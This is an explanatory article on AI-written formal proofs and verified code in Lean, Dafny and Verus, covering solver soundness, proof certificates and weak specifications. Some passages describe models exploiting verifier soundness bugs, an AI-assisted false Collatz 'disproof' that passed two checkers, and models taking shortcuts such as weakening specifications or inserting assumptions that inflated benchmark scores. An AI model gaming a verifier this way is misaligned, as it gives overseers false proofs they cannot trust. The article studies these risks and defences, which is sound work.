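In principle, Lean gives better feedback than Dafny. After each step of a proof, Lean can show exactly what is known and what remains to be proved, whereas Dafny reports which condition failed. The benchmarks made little use of this. Bursuc and colleagues point out that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while their models received it only five times per task. AlgoVeri also returned errors only after a model had submitted a whole file. Both benchmarks therefore probably underestimate how well a model can do in Lean when it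 can work through a proof step by step.

### The largest proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence against relying on a solver comes from mathematics. AI systems produced several enormous proofs in 2026, and they wrote them in Lean:

- In September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).
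- In the same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. It formulated the results fully in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts.
- In October, the company Axiom Math released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original version runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by people, produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days.
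- In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in 17 million lines.

Axiom's agents wrote an average of 1.8 million lines a day. At that rate, it matters much less that a small fact takes ten lines to prove in Lean and none in Dafny.

At this scale, an explicit proof also has the advantage that it can be checked without a new search. The Riemann proof came out on 20 November, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports one of the independent checks, in which a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) behind the results.

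A solver-backed proof as large as the finite-groups project would probably be hard to maintain. The project contains 2.05 million declarations, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. If each one were a Z3 query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing after a solver upgrade, about 20 would fail at every upgrade, and someone would have to repair them. Lean's tactics also search, and they can stop working when Lean changes. But they produce an explicit proof, and anyone who has saved it can check it again without the tactics.

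These projects show that strong models with a large budget can now succeed even when they have to write out a complete proof. They don't compare Lean with Dafny, because Dafny was never a realistic option. The mathematics the projects needed was in Lean's Mathlib or built on it, and Mathlib already contained a carefully reviewed statement of the Riemann hypothesis, while Dafny has nothing similar.

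There is some similar evidence for software. In a talk from June 2026, Lean's developers describe an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean without human help. It then proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original, up to a chosen size limit. They also describe a proof about Move, a language for smart contracts. The proof concerns Move's borrow checker, which controls how programs share references to data. It took a researcher and Claude 27 working days and 39,000 lines, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. People still had to supply the new proof strategies. Lean's developers chose these success stories, so we can't infer from them how often such attempts fail.

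### Combining the two kinds of tool

Leonardo de Moura created both Lean and Z3. At Microsoft, Z3 was good at finding bugs, but proofs about whole programs were too fragile. He started Lean in 2013 to bring interactive and automated proving together.

The `grind` tactic recently came out of that aim. It works much like an SMT solver, with E-matching and case splits, and has separate modules for integer arithmetic and polynomial equations. When it succeeds, it produces an ordinary Lean proof for the kernel to check, so a model can leave routine steps to `grind` and still get an explicit proof.

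Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean, goes further by letting people write programs and contracts in the style of Dafny. The difficulty has been speed, which the Lean talk illustrates with a program that reads a number b, sets a to b, and then repeatedly doubles a and subtracts b. If the input is 7, a goes from 7 to 14 and back to 7 each time. Every step of the proof that a ends up equal to the input is trivial, but with Lean's standard tactic framework, proof time grew faster than the length of the program.

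A new framework called SymM kept the growth proportional up to 1,000 repetitions. Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny before it moved to SymM. After the move, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. The developers call these results preliminary, and the benchmarks measure the verifier's speed, not how often a model succeeds with it.

Ciobâcă and colleagues propose adding an interactive proof mode to Dafny. When Z3 fails to prove a condition, the tool displays the known facts and the goal, much as Lean does. The user can then apply four tactics. `assert` and `assume` work as they do in Dafny, `case` splits the proof in two, and `check` tests whether Z3 can prove a given fact.

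For the lemma that x(x + 1) is even, the user can split on whether x is even. In the even case, two assertions finish the proof:

```
assert x == 2 * (x / 2);
assert x * (x + 1) == 2 * ((x / 2) * (x + 1));
```

If x is 6, the second line becomes 6 × 7 = 2 × (3 × 7). The odd case is similar. Once both cases are done, the tool prints the whole argument as normal Dafny code, which the user pastes into the program.

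The researchers designed this mode for people, but a model could use it too. Unlike a normal repair loop, it would let the model see the exact goal and test an idea with a Z3 call limited to a second or so, without rerunning Dafny on the whole file. However, the prototype supports only Booleans, integers and arithmetic, and has no induction tactic, so it could not yet help with proofs like the one about the set of a sequence's elements.

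## Can the solver's answer be trusted?

A Dafny proof ends when Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", normally without a proof that anyone can recheck, as they can with a Lean proof.

An answer of "satisfiable" is much easier to check than "unsatisfiable", because Z3 can return a model, and anyone can put the model's values into the formula to see whether they work. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a formula, mixing integers with the cosine function, that Z3 wrongly reported as satisfiable. Z3's model was invalid, so checking it would have exposed the mistake.

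Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example of a wrong "unsatisfiable". The formula describes a set of integers B:

```
B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}
0 is in B
the union of B with B has 4 members
```

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all these conditions, but Z3 answered that no such set exists. Nothing in the answer points to the mistake. A person can check the answer to this puzzle by hand, but not the answer to a query of several thousand lines.

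Dafny and Verus depend on the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers, which are the hard ones to check. A wrong "satisfiable" answer does less harm because it only makes the verifier reject a correct program.

### What an accepted proof relies on

Z3 is only one part of the trusted base:

| Part | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Dafny's parser and type checker | The Rust compiler's front end, and Verus's translation into its intermediate language, AIR |
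| Translation to formulas | Dafny to Boogie, then Boogie to formulas | AIR to formulas |
| Solver | Z3 | Z3 |
| Running the program | Dafny's compiler and the target language's own tools | The Rust compiler |

A mistake in the front end or the translation can produce a formula that does not match the program's meaning. Z3's answer is then correct for the formula but may be wrong for the program. The translation also supplies the axioms about sequences, sets and other built-in types, and if those axioms contradicted each other, Z3 could prove any assertion, including false ones.

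An interactive theorem prover has a much smaller trusted base, mainly its kernel. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) gives this as a reason to pair language models with Lean, where correctness depends on "a small, well-audited checker rather than a complex solver stack".

Kernels have bugs too, and AI has recently helped people find some of them. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that could make Lean's kernel accept any theorem, and the developers released a fix on 22 July 2026. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited another kernel bug. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

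An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that Lean accepted because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings.

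A small kernel can therefore be wrong. But Lean users can run several independent kernels on the same proof, as one of the checks on the Riemann proof did, and a false proof would then pass only if every kernel had a bug that let it through. Dafny users have only the query to give a second solver, which would have to solve it from scratch.

### Bugs that testers have found

Most of the evidence about solver bugs comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a fuzzer that changes the operators in existing formulas. In the year to September 2020, it found 819 bugs in Z3 and another solver, CVC4, that the solvers' developers confirmed. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, meaning the solver gave a wrong answer. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT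 Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 critical bugs in seven mature solvers.

More recent tests have found fewer soundness bugs. *Once4All* (2025) reports four, three in Z3 and one in cvc5, the successor to CVC4. The tests differ in length and method, so the counts don't show whether the solvers have improved. Three of the Z3 bugs that Once4All found, which may not be soundness bugs, had been in the solver for over six years.

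The counts also overstate the danger to program verifiers. *Typed Template Fuzzing* classifies its wrong "satisfiable" answer as a soundness bug, and the older counts probably include such cases too. Many of the other bugs involve solver features that verifiers never use. For example, the formula in Philipp's puzzle uses Z3's built-in theory of finite sets, which Verus never uses.

Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) fuzzed Dafny in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*. Testing a verifier requires programs whose correct verdict is known in advance, so they generated programs without loops, recursion or inputs. Each program had only one possible execution, and they could run it to find out which assertions were true, then check whether Dafny's verdicts matched.

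After three months on 100 machines, they had found 31 bugs, and Dafny's developers confirmed them all. Eleven were in the verifier. In eight of those, Dafny rejected something it should have accepted, such as the assertion that [1] is not a prefix of [2]. The other three were soundness bugs. In one, Dafny accepted a new array with no stated length, and the C# compiler then rejected the translated program. This is a real gap in the verifier, but much less serious than proving a false statement such as 1 = 2.

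Another 19 bugs were in Dafny's compilers, where they can make a correctly verified program run incorrectly. One test program creates a multiset containing a single 12 and sets the number of 12s to zero. It then prints whether 12 is still in the multiset and whether the multiset equals one containing only 42. The Java version printed the correct output, "false false", but the C# version printed "true false", the Go version "false true" and the JavaScript version "true true".

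*Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) covered more of the Dafny language, including loops and classes, and reported 24 further compiler bugs. Nine of these produced programs that ran but behaved differently from the Dafny source.

*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025), however, compared Boogie's verdicts on randomly generated programs with what those programs did, and Boogie never accepted an incorrect one. The paper suggests two reasons. Solver soundness bugs tend to need unusual formulas that random programs are unlikely to produce, and Boogie's translation makes it harder for a program's writer to control which formulas reach the solver.

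In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson accepts there is a strong case for treating verifiers as critical software, but is "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are.

### Why a persistent model makes rare bugs matter more

That doubt is reasonable when people write the proofs. For a false lemma to pass, an engineer would have to write an unusual formula by accident, and might become suspicious if an obviously false statement suddenly verified.

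A repair loop keeps going until the verifier accepts something. If the lemma is false, every correct rejection leads to another attempt, and only a mistake by the verifier can end the search in success. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a soundness bug. An engineer who makes ten attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a false proof accepted. For a group of agents that makes 100,000 independent attempts, the chance is

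1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. A model that writes ordinary proofs may never trigger a bug, however many it writes. But a model that looks for bugs can do much better than chance, because it can read the verifier's source code and try the unusual features that random tests miss. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that training models against a theorem prover will push them to look for such bugs.

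The Collatz disproof makes this risk more concrete, because it got past two checkers by combining separate bugs. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do unprompted, because a person directed the work.

### A certificate for four clauses

Instead of trusting the solver, one can require it to produce a certificate. The idea is easiest to see in propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false. Philipp uses these four clauses:

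```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

They cannot all be true. For instance, clause 1 fails if x and y are both false, and clause 4 fails if both are true. A solver can prove this with two more lines:

```
5.  x                  using 1, 2
6.  contradiction      using 5, 3, 4
```

To check line 5, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. For line 6, clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

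The certificate lists the clauses in the order the checker needs them, so the checker never has to search. One could also check four clauses by trying all four combinations of x and y, but 300 variables have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Certificates for hard problems can still be very long, and the largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes.

A checker for this format, called LRAT, can be small, but even small checkers have bugs. Philipp found that a widely used one, lrat-check, accepts a "contradiction" line that cites no clauses. It therefore accepts a proof that "x or y" and "not x or y" contradict each other, although both are true whenever y is true. A related checker, drat-trim, reads the number −010 as −8 because it treats a leading zero as marking base eight, as some programming languages do. These mistakes are a good reason to prove the checker correct.

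### What SMT adds

An SMT certificate also has to justify steps that involve more than "and", "or" and "not". For example, the statements a = b, p(a) and not p(b) contradict each other, but a SAT solver treats a = b, p(a) and p(b) as three unrelated variables, so it finds no contradiction. The certificate has to add the fact that if a = b and p(a) are true, then so is p(b). The checker accepts this because equal inputs give equal outputs.

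For linear arithmetic, the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality. Suppose the solver reports that 2x + y ≤ 5, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2 contradict each other. The multipliers are 1, 2 and 1, so the checker doubles the second inequality and adds the third to get 2x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts the first. The solver may have had to search for these multipliers, but the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

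Quantified facts are easy to check, even though they make the search difficult. The certificate records the value that the solver used, such as x = 0 in the earlier formula f(x + 1) > f(x), so the checker only has to confirm the resulting instance, f(1) > f(0).

Preprocessing needs more care. Before the search starts, Z3 rewrites the formula and introduces names for unknown objects, like j₀ for the offending position in the vector example. The checker has to confirm that each new name appears nowhere else. If a formula already contains k = 3 and the solver also uses k for "some even number", it creates a contradiction that was not in the original.

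A certificate can also be a valid proof of a different query from the one the solver was given. Philipp gave Sundance a script that temporarily assumes x = 1, withdraws the assumption, and then assumes x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, returned "unsatisfiable" and produced a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. A checker must therefore read the original query independently and reject any assumption no longer in force.

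### Certifying Verus's queries

Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build a system that applies all this to Verus. The agents modified Z3 to write a certificate whenever it answers "unsatisfiable". The certificate marks any step Z3 cannot justify as an explicit hole, and the check fails if the proof depends on that step.

The agents then wrote two checkers. They wrote one in Isabelle and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the query is unsatisfiable. They wrote the other, which is faster, in Rust and verified it with Verus. A query counts as certified only if both checkers accept it. Relying on the Rust checker alone would be circular, because Verus relies on Z3, but the Isabelle checker does not depend on Verus. A separate Isabelle checker handles queries about bit-vectors.

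The system also checks the last stage of Verus's translation. It recomputes the verification condition from the program in the intermediate language AIR and compares it with the query that Verus sent to Z3. The certificate then has to cover the exact text of that query.

Philipp ran the system on 20 Rust packages, known as crates. All 3,726 queries passed both the translation check and the certificate check. The two main checkers certified 3,710 of them, and the bit-vector checker certified the other 16. The times are from one laptop that was also doing other work:

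| Code | Queries | Verification | Certification and translation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for a logic-programming solver | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example crates | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

Overall, checking took about as long as verification, but the ratio varied widely. The first crate took seven times as long to check as to verify, while the SMT checker took only 58% as long. A project that added certificates might have to allow for either.

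Saved certificates could also help with instability, because an old certificate is still valid after a solver upgrade if the query has not changed.

Philipp also used the verified checkers and other solvers to find soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3, and in three proof checkers. None of the solver defects affects the certified queries. Philipp reported three Z3 problems on 18 November 2026, and Z3's maintainers closed all three reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

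### What stays in the trusted base

None of the 20 crates was third-party code. Three were the system's own checkers, nine came from Philipp's earlier Verus tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to try out Verus's features. The agents designed the certificate format around what these crates needed, so a 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. The format doesn't cover queries about strings, for example. The result shows that complete certification is possible for real Verus queries, but not how much of an operating system or storage system it would cover.

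The Verus front end also stays in the trusted base, and Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version used. In two of them, Verus accepts recursive types it should reject, and in the third it treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal. Each bug allows Verus to verify a false postcondition for a program that uses no bypass construct. Certificates cannot catch these bugs, because the error occurs when Verus translates the Rust program into AIR, and the query that then reaches Z3 really is unsatisfiable.

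*Peregrine* (Rhee, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether two packet-processing programs do the same thing. The paper proves in Rocq that the tool's translation into formulas is correct, but the tool still relies on Z3's answers without checking them. Philipp's system checks the answers but not the whole translation. A verifier that checked the answers and had a proven translation would remove the need to trust either the solver or the verifier's own front end, though proving a translation correct is much harder for Rust than for a small language with no unbounded loops.

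The checkers also consist largely of unreviewed code by AI agents, which wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The proofs in that code don't need human review, but some of the parsers that read the queries have neither a proof nor human review. When agents reviewing the code deliberately put 18 errors into the bit-vector parser, the original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false proofs. New tests catch all 18.

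Separate agents also reviewed the formal description of AIR six times. It failed four of the reviews, although the system's own tests passed in full each time. In one case, two parsers read a specially written symbol differently, and a false query passed every check. The agents fixed the problem, but nearly all the agents that wrote or reviewed the code used the same model, so they may miss the same errors.

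People reviewed only the specifications, about 2,500 lines of Isabelle and a similar amount of Verus. These define what it means for a query to be unsatisfiable, and no checker can determine whether they match what Philipp intended.

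## What can be wrong with a program that verifies?

Suppose that Dafny, Z3 and the compiler have no bugs. A program that verifies then meets its specification on every valid input, but the specification may not describe what anyone wanted. Here is a contract for a sorting method, with a body that Dafny accepts:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j | 0 <= i < j < |r| :: r[i] <= r[j]
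{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires the output to be in order, and an empty list has no two entries out of order. Adding `|r| == |s|` would rule out the empty list but still allow a list of zeros. Even if the output also had to contain the same set of numbers, the method could turn [3, 5, 3] into [3, 5, 5]. The missing clause is

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

Multisets keep track of repeats, so for [3, 5, 3] only [3, 3, 5] now meets the contract.

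### Faults in the specification

The first sorting contract is too weak because it allows outputs that nobody wanted. Real systems have had the same problem. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The system carried out each request exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled the code that discards duplicates, the altered system still verified. A later project, IronSpec, found ten faults in the specifications of six verified Dafny systems, and each fault allowed an incorrect program to verify.

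Contradictory preconditions are worse, because they allow any output at all. Suppose a search method needs a non-empty list in strictly increasing order, and its author writes this:

```
requires |s| > 0
requires forall i, j | 0 <= i < |s| && 0 <= j < |s| :: s[i] < s[j]
```

The author forgot the condition i < j. With i and j both 0, the second line requires s[0] < s[0], so no list satisfies both preconditions. The verification condition P ⟹ W is then true whatever the body does. If verified code calls the method, Dafny reports an error because it cannot prove the preconditions there, but it does not check callers outside Dafny.

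One test for this fault is to add `assert false` at the end of the code. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions contradict each other. Silva and colleagues point out that the assumptions may be contradictory even if Dafny doesn't prove it, because the solver can fail to find a contradiction just as it can fail to find any other proof. In the example above, Z3 may not find the contradiction unless the code mentions some entry of `s`.

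A specification can also rest on a wrong description of the environment, such as the processor, the network or a library. The description of the PowerPC processor used by CompCert, a verified C compiler, did not limit the size of a number in one kind of instruction. The real instruction has a limited number of bits for it, so the proof could cover output that no PowerPC can run. The proof of Amazon's authorization engine also depends on the accuracy of 1,557 lines describing Java libraries.

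Finally, a specification can be correct but leave out a property that matters. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) presents proofs that Rust code computes what the cryptographic standards require and never panics, Rust's term for stopping on an error. An attacker may still learn a secret key from side effects, such as how long a calculation takes. The developers wrote the code in a style meant to prevent such leaks, but the proofs do not cover them.

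### Verified programs that ran out of time

Speed is another property that specifications usually leave out, and Breen and colleagues measured the effect. Their system AxDafny had written verified solutions to 75 easy and 52 medium programming-competition problems. They compiled these programs to Python and ran them on the competitions' original tests, with the original time limits:

| Difficulty | Verified programs | Passed | Exceeded the time limit | Exceeded the memory limit |
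|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the failures was a wrong answer, which is some evidence that the specifications were adequate. But the evidence is incomplete for 89 of the 127 programs, because a program that runs out of time on a test gives no answer for it.

Breen and colleagues give two causes. First, the specifications do not limit time or memory, so the model can choose an algorithm that is easy to verify but slow. Merge sort and a method that compares every pair both meet the corrected sorting contract, but to sort 200,000 numbers, merge sort makes about 3.5 million comparisons and the pairwise method makes about 20 billion.

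The second cause is the translation to Python. Dafny's sets and maps rely on supporting code that can be slower than Python's own sets and maps. The researchers wrote a compatibility layer to reduce this slowdown, but they did not measure how many of the remaining failures the slowdown explains. The table therefore doesn't show how often the model chose a slow algorithm.

An engineer could limit a program's running time by adding to its contract a ghost variable that counts loop iterations and a postcondition that bounds the count. Someone would also have to check that every loop updates the counter, since the bound would be meaningless if one didn't.

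### Keeping the model to helpers

The soundness argument for helper assertions assumes that the program and its specification stay the same, and that the verifier proves every assertion. Models have sometimes used shortcuts that break these conditions, and Banerjee and colleagues believe that undetected shortcuts inflated some earlier benchmark scores. A system therefore has to check what the model changed as well as run the verifier.

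DafnyPro has the model return the whole program, because annotations can belong in many places. It then uses Dafny's parser to remove the annotations and compares the rest with the original. If anything differs, DafnyPro rejects the attempt before running the verifier.

That comparison would not work for the competition problems, where the model must also write the program. AxDafny instead extracts the `requires` and `ensures` clauses from both files and checks that all the original ones are still there. This lets the model add contracts for its own helper methods and lemmas. For the task's target method, an exact match is safer, because an extra precondition weakens the guarantee just as a missing postcondition does.

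Comparing clauses is not enough if they refer to definitions elsewhere. The sorting contract could be written as

```
  ensures Sorted(r) && SameElements(r, s)
```

and its meaning would then depend on how the file defines `Sorted` and `SameElements`. In the study of 37 algorithms, Wesselink and colleagues therefore lock the contract together with every definition it depends on, including those in shared libraries. Claude can propose a change, but it takes effect only if a person confirms it. Other checks ensure that Claude adds only ghost code to the generated program.

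AxDafny, DafnyBench and the 37-algorithm workflow also reject constructs that bypass proof, such as `assume` and axioms. Rejecting them all works for benchmarks, but real projects need some of them. *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains that they exist to state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) distinguishes placeholders for unfinished proofs from axioms that the developers intend to keep, such as basic facts about the number system behind a cipher. A filter for such a project needs a list of approved axioms so it can reject any new ones.

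The checks become part of the trusted base. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes an audit of AI-written proofs in the interactive theorem prover Rocq. A bug in the audit script could let an invalid proof through even if Rocq's kernel is sound, and nobody has formally verified the script. The tools the model uses to search for a proof do not have to be trusted, because the audit examines only the finished file.

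### Assumptions that remain

Even after a project verifies, someone has to find out which assumptions it relies on without proof. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) proposes tracing which assumptions each proof used. If an assumption is about code the team has not verified yet, the team can remove it by verifying that code. If it is about an outside library, the team can review the assumption and, where possible, test it at run time. The same analysis finds assumptions that no proof uses, such as those an engineer added while debugging and forgot to delete.

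Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) show in *Fewer Assumptions by Design* how much a "verified" result can conceal. They used AI agents to specify and verify doubly linked lists in Verus. Each entry in such a list records the entries before and after it. Neighboring entries' records must always agree, so the proof of even a small change involves the whole list.

In one long session, Claude reduced the `assume` statements from 75 to 11. Verus then reported 45 verified items and no errors, with the 11 assumptions still in place. All 11 concerned the link between the chain of entries in memory and the mathematical sequence in the specification, so a central part of the proof was assumed.

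The researchers then turned what they had learned into a set of instructions for agents and tried it on three implementations. The "index" version keeps its entries in an array and refers to them by position:

| Implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, run 1 | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
| Index, run 2 | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
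| Index, run 3 | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Index, run 4 | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

All six agents had the same instructions to minimize assumptions. With so few runs, we can't conclude much from the table about which model is better, but it shows why counting `assume` statements can mislead. The proof for Rust's standard list has none, but it treats every operation that touches memory as an axiom, so it could not reveal a bug in the list's code.

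Run 2 assumed nothing, which makes its proof more trustworthy, but its specification is weaker than run 3's. Its postconditions describe which entries are in the list and which come first and last, but not the exact order of the others. A method that rearranged the middle of the list might therefore still verify. Run 3's specification gives the exact sequence after each operation.

### Measuring what a contract allows

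DafnyCert, a tool that Silva and colleagues presented in November 2026, measures a specification's strength by the outputs it allows. For an input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition. They define four cases:

- A specification is strong if it has valid inputs and A(x) contains exactly one output for each of them.
- It is weak if A(x) contains more than one output for some valid input.
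- It is vacuous if no input satisfies the preconditions.
- It is infeasible if A(x) is empty for some valid input.

The sorting contract with only the order clause is weak, and the one with both clauses is strong.

To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert makes small changes to the method's body and keeps the versions that still verify. It then runs them alongside the original until one gives a different output. The two programs and the input on which they differ form a certificate that anyone can check.

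One method in a benchmark calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The benchmark had labelled the method's specification strong, but its only postcondition is that the answer is not negative, so a body that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original body returns 462.

To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert calls the method twice on the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the outputs are equal. For the sorting method, a simplified version would be:

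```
method SortTwice(s: seq<int>) returns (a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
  ensures a == b
{
  a := Sort(s);
  b := Sort(s);
}
```

Dafny uses the contract of `Sort` here, not its body, so it can prove a = b only if the contract allows a single output. If the contract has only the order clause, the proof must fail. With both clauses, the outputs are equal, but Dafny would probably need a helper lemma stating that two ordered lists with the same elements are the same list.

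In the tests, 72 strong specifications needed extra proof steps of this kind, and 59 of them needed a recursive lemma. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote nearly all the certificates that DafnyCert could not find by itself, for both strong and weak specifications, completing 336 at an average of $0.27 each. The same validator checked every certificate, so their reliability does not depend on Claude's.

Silva and colleagues applied the method to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. DafnyCert certified 91.3% of them automatically, and the rest were certified with Claude's help and some manual work. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. In a sample that included 431 weak specifications, a crude change exposed 69% of the weak specifications by replacing the whole body with default outputs, much like the sorting method that returns an empty list.

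Most of the weak specifications came from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark for which a language model wrote specifications, some of them intended to be weak, so their high share does not show how often people write weak specifications. The labelling errors are more informative. Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak (70.2%). In the other benchmark, people had labelled 218 specifications, and 19 of those they labelled strong were weak. Across both benchmarks, 16.3% of the labels did not match the certificates.

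A strong specification can still be wrong. If the task is to sort a list in ascending order, a contract that requires descending order allows only one output, but it is the wrong one. Silva and colleagues found a specification in the human-labelled benchmark that allowed only one behaviour, which was different from the one in the task's description. A weak specification is sometimes correct, for example when the task is to find any position of a number that occurs several times. The certificates show what a contract allows, but someone still has to compare that with what the task requires.

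### Testing specifications that models write

Checking whether a specification matches its purpose requires an independent record of that purpose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses tests from Codeforces, a programming-competition site, as that record. For each of 581 problems, a model reads the English description and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. *Verus-SpecGym* then converts these into executable code and checks whether the specification accepts valid inputs, rejects invalid ones, accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

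Many of the tests come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's programs. An average problem has over 200 tests, and the model gets only three of them.

A simple search problem illustrates the four checks. The task is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or to return −1 if k is not there. Each of these specifications has one fault:

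| Fault | Test that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every entry to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | No guarantee for lists with repeated entries |
| The precondition does not require a sorted list | Accepts the invalid list [3, 2, 3] | A correct binary search does not verify |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | Rejects −1 when k = 24 is not in the list | No program can verify |
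| The postcondition accepts any position of k | Accepts position 3 for k = 20, although the first is 1 | A wrong program can verify |

The first and fourth faults are dangerous because everything appears to work. The second and third are a nuisance, but they make verification fail, so someone will investigate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open models for between 21.5% and 25.5%. Each model had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Many of the open models' failures were specifications that did not compile, so their low scores partly reflect difficulty writing valid Verus code.

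Without the tests that use invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%. About a quarter of those apparent successes accepted an input they should have rejected or allowed a wrong answer, and an engineer who tried only correct examples would have missed these errors.

The difficulty was often in writing the specification rather than solving the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single correct output for every input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them (82%) when asked to write a Python program instead.

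These scores could be too high, because no finite set of tests can catch every fault. They also come from short, self-contained problems with careful descriptions. Most software has neither such a description nor a collection of tests designed to expose faults, so writing its specification is probably harder.

### How much of the specification can a model write?

The division of labour between model and verifier depends on fixing the statement before the model tries to prove it. If one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, the verifier still guarantees that the program meets the specification. But if the model misunderstood the task, the specification and the program can both reflect the same misunderstanding.

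Having the model review its own specifications catches only some of the errors. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge specifications it had written, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

Breen and colleagues checked their 250 competition specifications in several ways. People reviewed the drafts, which a model had helped to write. A language model also compared the specifications with the problem descriptions and flagged 14, all of which the researchers corrected. One of the 14 described a choice of objects as a list but did not forbid choosing the same object twice.

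Constant and empty outputs were also tried on 234 of the specifications, and none verified. This rules out the crudest weaknesses, but a similar test missed nearly a third of the weak specifications in DafnyCert's sample.

In the 37-algorithm study, each contract's reviewer also sees which ambiguities Claude resolved while drafting it. Wesselink and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer can still miss errors, which could compromise the whole verification.

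The separation was weakest for Edmonds' blossom algorithm, where people only chose the problem and monitored progress. The paper does not report how closely anyone examined the contracts Claude wrote. Claude used an existing Isabelle proof as a guide, which gave some protection against a wrong statement, but a new program would have no such guide.

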